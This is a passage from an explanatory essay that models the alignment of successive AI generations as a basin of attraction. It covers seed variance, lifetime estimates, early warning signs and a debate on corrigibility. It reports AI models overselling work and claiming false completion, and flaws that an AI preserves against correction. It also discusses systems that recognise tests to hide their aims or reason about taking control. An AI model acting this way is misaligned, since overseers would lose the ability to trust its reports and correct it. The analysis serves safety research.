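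Other measurements of the variation between seeds differ widely. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), rates of refusal and unsafe answers differed between two seeds by at most 0.02 to 0.08, depending on the measure. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times for each of two objectives and measured what it calls behavioural dependence. When the objective rewarded accuracy, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign depended on the seed. When it rewarded faithful reasoning, they ranged only from 0.063 to 0.110. The choice of objective might therefore affect σ, but three runs per objective are too few to be sure.

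The noise also depends on which parts of training a developer repeats. Across 150 small models, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributed 49% of the variance in overall safety-failure rates to the choice of data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed in later training. Repeating only the last stage would therefore miss most of the random variation.

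Ordinary error bars can hide this variation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) measured misalignment after reinforcement learning, with four or five training runs per condition. It notes that error bars based on test scores pooled across runs can understate the differences between runs. Testing one model a thousand times measures that model's score precisely but provides no information about σ.

These numbers are not enough to calculate a lifetime, because no study has located the edge of an alignment basin on the scale it uses for its scores. A σ of 0.04 would be small if the edge were 0.5 away but large if it were 0.1 away.

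### The shape of the variation

The size of the rarest errors matters as much as the size of typical ones, and a few runs aren't enough to measure it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They read the low score as an occasional failure rather than part of an even scatter around an average. Accuracy isn't alignment, but the same pattern in alignment scores would be dangerous, because most generations would look normal while a few would have large errors.

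Larger collections of runs offer some support for this picture. *PolyPythias* (2025) analysed 50 pretraining runs (ten seeds at each of five model sizes) and found that training was mostly consistent, with some outliers. In *SAHOO*, one task accounted for 117 of the 170 times that a cycle undid earlier progress. Neither result measures the tail of alignment errors, but both show that a typical run can be a poor guide to the worst one.

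If one training run in 100 goes badly wrong, a study with five seeds has a 5% chance of including such a run. With 50 seeds the chance is 39%, and with about 300 it is 95%. Published alignment studies that use three to five seeds therefore can't distinguish Gaussian noise from noise with a heavy tail.

### How little a short history reveals

A developer could ignore a and σ and count generations without a failure. After n such generations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure chance per generation, h, is the value at which the probability of no failures, (1 − h)^n, equals 5%.

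| Generations without failure | Failure chance could be as high as | Expected lifetime could be as short as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 generations |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 500 |

Ten clean generations therefore don't rule out an average lifetime of only four. Showing that T is at least 500 takes about 1,500 clean generations, but a lineage whose T is exactly 500 has only a 5% chance of lasting that long. Developers could instead run 150 separate lineages for ten generations each, but they would probably still underestimate h, because a lineage that starts near zero is less likely to escape in its early generations than later.

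The alternative is to measure a, σ and R and use the formula for T. This makes better use of a short history, but the exponential turns small measurement errors into large errors in T. For a straight-line map with the illustrative values a = 0.9, R = 1 and σ = 0.12, the exponent is 6.6. A developer who measured σ as 0.10, a sixth too low, would get an exponent of 9.5 and overstate T about 18-fold.

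Estimating σ to within a sixth at 95% confidence takes about 70 generations, even if the noise is Gaussian and the developer already knows a. With ten generations, the true σ could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.75 times the estimate. If the estimate were 0.10, the exponent could be anywhere from 3.1 to 19.5, and the exponential from 22 to 280 million. Estimates from three runs are much less precise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three scores, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The exponents at the two ends of that interval would differ by a factor of about 145.

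Errors in estimating a cause similar problems, and they tend to make a lineage look safer than it is. By a standard approximation, the usual estimate of a from n successive generations is too low by about 2a/n on average. With 30 generations and a true value of 0.9, a typical estimate would be 0.84. If σ is 0.10, this error raises the exponent from 9.5 to 14.7 and overstates T almost 200-fold.

The basin width is even harder to estimate, because a lineage that has stayed near the centre doesn't show where the edge is. Developers would have to deliberately place systems far from the intended aims and see whether their successors recovered.

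### Warning signs before an escape

If a lineage's correction weakens gradually, its errors might provide a warning. As a rises towards 1, errors take longer to fade and their long-run spread grows. Ecologists and climate scientists call this critical slowing down and look for it before sudden changes. The table uses the straight-line formula with R = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Contraction factor a | Generations to halve an error | Long-run spread, in units of σ | Exponent |
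|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 1.7 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

The danger increases well before the signs become obvious. When a rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the spread grows by only about a third, but the exponential falls by a factor of about 5,000. A developer watching a single lineage would need roughly 210 generations before the change and 210 after it to reliably detect that a had changed.

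Deliberate tests would be much quicker. Developers could give a copy of the system an error of 5σ, train one successor from it and measure how much of the error remains. About 30 such tests before the change and 30 after it would detect the same rise in a, and developers could run them in parallel. Roe and colleagues ran a simple form of this test with their seeded traits. Repeating the test with larger errors could also show where the pull starts to fade, although copies with large errors might be dangerous.

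These signs appear only if the basin is changing. Noise can also carry a lineage out of a basin that stays the same, and then neither a nor the usual spread changes beforehand. The only sign is the error's final rise toward the edge, and most such rises reverse before reaching it. In the base example, where the edge is at 0.5, a lineage whose error has reached 0.4 has at most an 11% chance of leaving within five generations.

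An alarm at that level could still be useful if responding to it took little effort. A settled lineage is beyond 0.4 in only about one generation in 60, so developers who returned to an earlier system at every alarm would rarely have to do so. This assumes they can measure the alignment error accurately, which they can't do with present tests.

The error gives no warning of a sudden jump, because each kick is independent of the past. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, for example, no trend in the models' earlier scores could have predicted the jump. Developers might get some warning if they know they have changed the data or the training method, since such changes can make a large kick more likely.

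Signals inside the model might also help developers detect a sudden jump. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for such signals by training models in and out of misalignment and checking their weights and gradients for changes that marked the switch. The signals were inconsistent and did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The models' internal representations shifted back and forth whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. Unless researchers find better signals, developers can catch a sudden jump only after it has happened, by testing the new system before it trains a successor.

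## Whether there is a basin, and whether its errors are small

Every lifetime calculated so far depends on two assumptions: that inherited errors shrink from one generation to the next, and that the errors each generation adds are small compared with the basin. Nobody has established either assumption, and alignment researchers disagree about both. The numbers below are again illustrations, not estimates for real AI systems.

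### When testing stops finding faults

The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen makes the most detailed case against the basin in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He starts from ordinary engineering, in which people build a flawed version, watch it break, work out why and fix it. Corrigibility is attractive because a corrigible AI system would let people keep doing this. Gillen doubts that repeated testing and fixing will make a roughly corrigible system fully corrigible. He does not object to corrigibility as an aim, or to designs whose makers understand in advance why the system will stay correctable.

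His example is a cargo ship of a kind nobody has built before. The builder can test it on a lake as often as they like, but must then promise a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks, drag and poor handling under load show up on the lake, so the builder fixes them. After that the ship passes every lake test, and the builder learns nothing from running more. The builder must still estimate how hard ocean waves hit and how much salt weakens the parts, which takes a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

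Developers do most of their testing before an AI system has helped run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself or thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen uses human psychology to illustrate flaws that such tests would miss. A person may have a desire they never notice because it is out of reach, or good habits that last only until the person examines them. Someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's approval may learn the mentor's blind spots well enough to exploit them.

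Training methods add to the problem because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which makes the behaviour disappear whether or not its cause does. Suppose a system has a visible error x and a hidden error y, and tests measure x + 0.05y. If x is 0 and y is 0.4, the test result is 0.02. Training that brings this result to zero with the smallest total change moves x to −0.02 and y to 0.399. The tests then show no error to train against, although more than 99% of the hidden error remains. If new conditions later make y count in full, the total error becomes 0.38, most of the way to a basin edge at 0.5, even though neither x nor y has changed since training.

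In the model, this is a strong pull in the visible direction and almost none in the hidden one. It also changes what the expected lifetime means, because a lineage with a large enough hidden error starts outside the basin without any push from noise.

Gillen concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail" after imagining how an AI might work inside and listing flaws that testing would miss. He grants that this exercise could exaggerate the risk, because it encourages listing far-fetched flaws, or understate it, because nobody thinks of every flaw. His near-certainty therefore depends on personal judgement, unlike the narrower point that passing the available tests leaves a system's aims partly undetermined.

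How much the narrower point matters depends on how different the new conditions are. One commenter suggested that the ocean might be similar enough to the lake that doubling the ship's strength would be enough. Another pointed out that engineers can soak bolts in warm seawater to get ten years of corrosion in about a month, but this works only for a builder who already knows that corrosion matters.

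### Ways to keep finding faults

Gillen considers a proposal to change the AI's conditions slowly. Researchers would keep looking for situations that bring out bad behaviour and train against it, while the AI gradually took on more of the research. He expects this to fail once the AI is better at research than people. If such a system discovered that it would rather not be corrigible, it could recognise a test and pass it.

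Developers could also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Gillen replies that a dormant desire or an unexamined habit won't appear there in advance. Models also plan internally before they write, so a future system might weigh the consequences of writing a thought down. He expects developers to see ambiguous signs of trouble, retrain until the signs disappear, and then trust the system with more.

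A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage where an AI notices its aims starting to shift and reports this while it still wants to help. Gillen accepted that this could happen but thought the shift would be abrupt in most of his examples, since people who see that a habit works against them usually stop endorsing it at once. Others answered that people take a long time to change habits and often lose their religion in stages. Gillen agreed that losing a religion was a decent analogy and compared developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early and sometimes succeeds.

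This disagreement is about the size of the kicks. If aims shift in stages, some generations are off-centre but still inside the basin, where correction can act on them, whereas if aims shift all at once, the lineage leaves the basin in one large kick.

A researcher at Anthropic also doubts that anyone will solve alignment definitively in time, but expects that developers can "muddle through" without deep understanding and probably reach a good outcome. Gillen agrees that catching each fault improves the odds a little. The two disagree about how much risk remains once the visible faults are gone.

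### Errors that a system preserves

Another commenter argued that the AI and its developers don't have to catch every flaw, because the lineage will converge if they make progress on average. In the model, this means a is below 1. Gillen answered that some flaws do correct themselves, but that these were never the important ones. He thinks the important flaws affect the kind of property that Yudkowsky (2016) describes in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, which a self-modifying AI will keep at whatever value it already has.

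Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want to become a killer. A Gandhi who already wanted to kill would also refuse a pill that changed him back, so the refusal preserves whatever aims he has rather than pulling him towards peaceful ones. A lineage that preserves its aims in this way passes on its inherited error in full (a = 1). In the base example (σ = 0.1 and R = 0.5), it would last about 30 generations on average, rather than more than 500.

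Corrigibility, as Christiano describes it, is meant to avoid this, but it works only for some flaws. If an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to follow all instructions. But suppose an AI does whatever its supervisor wants unless doing so would drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. It would seem almost perfectly corrigible, since the exception would hardly ever matter, yet it would resist any attempt to remove it. So how often an error affects behaviour is a poor guide to whether later generations will correct it.

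Random errors may even favour the wrong resting points. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives the example of trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of these values is simpler than balancing both, so a process that drops one by mistake can settle there. The nearest way out of the basin might then lead to an attractive simplification of people's values rather than an obviously hostile aim.

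The pull could also fade as a system learns. An AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want has less reason to defer as it becomes surer. If it averages equally reliable observations, a new correction moves its estimate 10% of the way toward the new value after nine earlier observations, and 1% after 99. One of Gillen's critics considers this harmless, since a good reasoner would look for new explanations if people gave it strong evidence of a mistake. That holds if the AI interprets the evidence correctly, but more corrections may not help if its mistake is in how it interprets them.

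### Stability in a million directions

Another dispute is about how many ways a system can change. One critic of the basin claim imagined a corrigible neural network with a million parameters. The network is in a basin only if something pulls it back when it drifts in any of the million directions, and each added condition makes the claim less likely. If each direction independently had a one-in-a-million chance of lacking a pull, the chance that all million had one would be 37%. At one in 100,000 per direction, that chance would fall to about one in 22,000.

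The main reply was that the directions aren't independent. Valleys exist, even though the ground has to rise in infinitely many directions from the lowest point, because the same geological processes shape all the slopes. Similarly, a single proof that 1 + 1 = 2 rules out infinitely many other answers. Another participant contrasted this with somebody's claim to be the only person with a certain name, which requires checking everyone else. The dispute is over whether the stability of corrigibility is more like the arithmetic or the claim about the name.

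The only argument that might cover drift in every direction is that a corrigible system wants to stay corrigible, so it will notice and reverse any drift. This works well for changes that the system chooses. Even if most possible changes would make it less corrigible, it can avoid them, just as a careful person can handle a glass without breaking it. The argument works less well for changes that damage the system's ability to notice drift. The critic's example was an AI whose grasp of what people want, understanding of how they communicate and monitoring of itself all shift at once. The critic also doubted that an AI could predict how an insight would change its aims before having the insight. If developers could measure corrigibility directly, they could train against drift in every direction, but nobody knows how to measure it that way.

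Random cross-effects can destroy a basin even if there is a pull in every direction. Suppose each kind of error shrinks to 0.8 of its size per generation but also leaks into every other kind by a random share, typically τ. By a standard result on large random matrices, the errors die away only if τ times the square root of the number of directions is below 0.2. So τ must be below 0.02 with 100 directions and below 0.0002 with a million.

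Real cross-effects are not random, however, and not every parameter matters for a system's aims. A defender of the basin suggested that likely changes fall within a few directions. If only a few dozen directions matter, the limit on τ is much less strict. Counting parameters therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but because there are so many, the basin's defenders have to explain what creates the pull.

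They also need to separate the claim that a fully corrigible system will stay corrigible despite small random changes from the claim that a *partly* corrigible system will help people make it fully corrigible. The first could be true even if the basin is very narrow, but the second requires a wide one.

The guess that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others is a reasonable compromise, but a lineage could still leave quickly through a thin direction. Suppose the edge is 1 away in most directions and only 0.2 away in one, with a = 0.8 and σ = 0.1 throughout. In the thin direction, the edge is only 1.2 long-run standard deviations from the centre. A settled error would be beyond it 23% of the time, and the lineage would leave within a handful of generations. The commenter who made the guess added that people would have to be careful, for example by building systems that remove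 mistakes from their own reasoning faster than they add them. In the model, noise has to be especially low in the thin directions, so developers would need to know which directions are thin.

### One large change or many small ones

Joshua Clymer, who also worked on the drift simulations, argues for optimism in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He is responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict how an AI will behave once it has far more power than it had in training. Clymer replies that no generation has to gain that much power at once.

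Suppose an AI reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert 12 months. Developers ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, and that system then builds the next. The plan works only if building a trustworthy 24-month system is itself a 12-month task. Clymer suggests that many copies of the weaker AI could jointly grade the stronger one, or that the weaker AI could test it on forecasting questions drawn from historical data, with the answers hidden. He calls the result a "basin of instruction following". He thinks splitting one huge change into many small ones helps because the amount of AI labour available for oversight grows along with capability.

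Suppose that, in the model, one large change adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the basin's edge is also at 0.5, so the change fails 32% of the time. If developers divide it into 25 smaller changes, whether this helps depends on how much error each one adds.

| Error added by each small change | Noise scale per step | Total risk if a = 0.8 | Total risk with no pull |
|---|---|---|---|
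| Proportional to the size of the change | 0.02 | negligible | less than one in a million |
| Proportional to the square root of the size | 0.1 | about 4% | about half |
| The same for any change | 0.5 | almost certain failure | almost certain failure |

In the middle row, small steps are much safer than one large change if correction works between steps, and more dangerous if it doesn't. The last row describes errors, such as a bug in the training code, that come from training a successor at all, however similar it is to its predecessor.

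The table is calculated for errors in random directions. If growing capability shifts aims in the same direction at every step, 25 shifts of 0.02 add up to 0.5 without correction, the same as the single large change. With correction at a = 0.8, the error would settle at only 0.1. Clymer and Gillen therefore disagree less about the size of the steps than about whether correction works on the errors that matter.

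One commenter objected that some alignment is lost in each generation. If alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each generation, the chance of keeping it would be 82% after 10 generations and 36% after 50. The 98% is only an example, but at that rate alignment would last 50 generations on average, and lasting longer would require a higher survival rate.

The commenter also expected each level of capability to bring a different kind of problem. An overseer that doesn't invent facts is better than one that does, but that hardly helps it deal with flattery. In computer security, people keep fixing holes, but new features keep opening others, so the number of holes doesn't fall steadily to zero. In the model, this would mean that new directions keep appearing, and a pull in the old directions is little evidence of a pull in the new ones.

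Others thought that one of the small steps would turn out to be large. An AI that can carry out a year of research probably reasons well enough to ask why it is doing the work and what would happen if it took control. Its abilities might have grown only slightly, but its view of its own situation could change completely, which would be a rare large kick in a series of otherwise small steps.

Clymer's chain also depends on a good first system. He thinks that current models understand instructions and follow them well beyond their training, and he argues that the evidence on whether they will scheme is too messy for anyone to be confident either way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on larger and harder tasks, which would include building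 a trustworthy successor.

Staying in the basin may also take continuing work. In Redwood Research's account of the "Basin of Good Deference", keeping successors aligned, wise and competent could take negligible effort compared with making them more capable, or ten times as much. The account's guess is that a well-prepared first system would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as a month. In the model, a then depends partly on how much effort goes into correction, and a lineage in a race might lose its pull because there was no time for that work.

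### Observations that would separate the views

One of Clymer's commenters proposed a simple test, tracking whether alignment scores rise or fall over successive systems. Falling scores would be evidence against a basin. Rising scores would be much weaker evidence for one, because Gillen also expects the visible faults to disappear. The views' predictions differ more for errors that ordinary tests don't measure.

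| View | In the model | What developers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigible systems repair their successors | a below 1 in every direction that matters | Deliberately added errors shrink, even under new conditions |
| Some directions lack a pull | a = 1 or more in at least one direction | Most added errors shrink, but some persist or grow |
| Testing runs out of visible faults | a near 1 in a hidden direction, perhaps with a large starting error | Scores improve on familiar tests while faults remain under new conditions |
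| Aims can change abruptly | rare large kicks | A sudden jump with no earlier trend |
| Small steps keep errors small | σ falls with the size of the step, and a stays below 1 | Smaller changes give less scatter, at every level of capability |

In a useful experiment, developers could start several lineages from the same system with different random seeds. They would keep some unfamiliar conditions out of training and routine tests, such as new tools, much longer tasks or permission to redesign parts of the training. After 25 generations, they would test every lineage under those conditions.

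If σ is 0.1 and a is 0.8, the lineages' errors should have a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.5 in a direction with no pull. Five lineages would be enough to detect that difference about nine times in ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The average error matters too, because a hidden flaw in the common ancestor would shift all the lineages together without changing their spread.

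Developers could test the small-steps argument by training successors with changes of different sizes and comparing the scatter. Halving the change would halve the scatter in the first row of the earlier table, reduce it by 29% in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

A system that recognised the reserved conditions as a test could still hide its aims. Developers also cannot safely test the most important change, in which an AI has a real opportunity to take control, but they can test a series of milder changes, each larger than the last. Clymer's view becomes more plausible if systems that pass the earlier tests keep behaving well after each new change, while Gillen's becomes more plausible if each change exposes serious faults that all the earlier tests missed.
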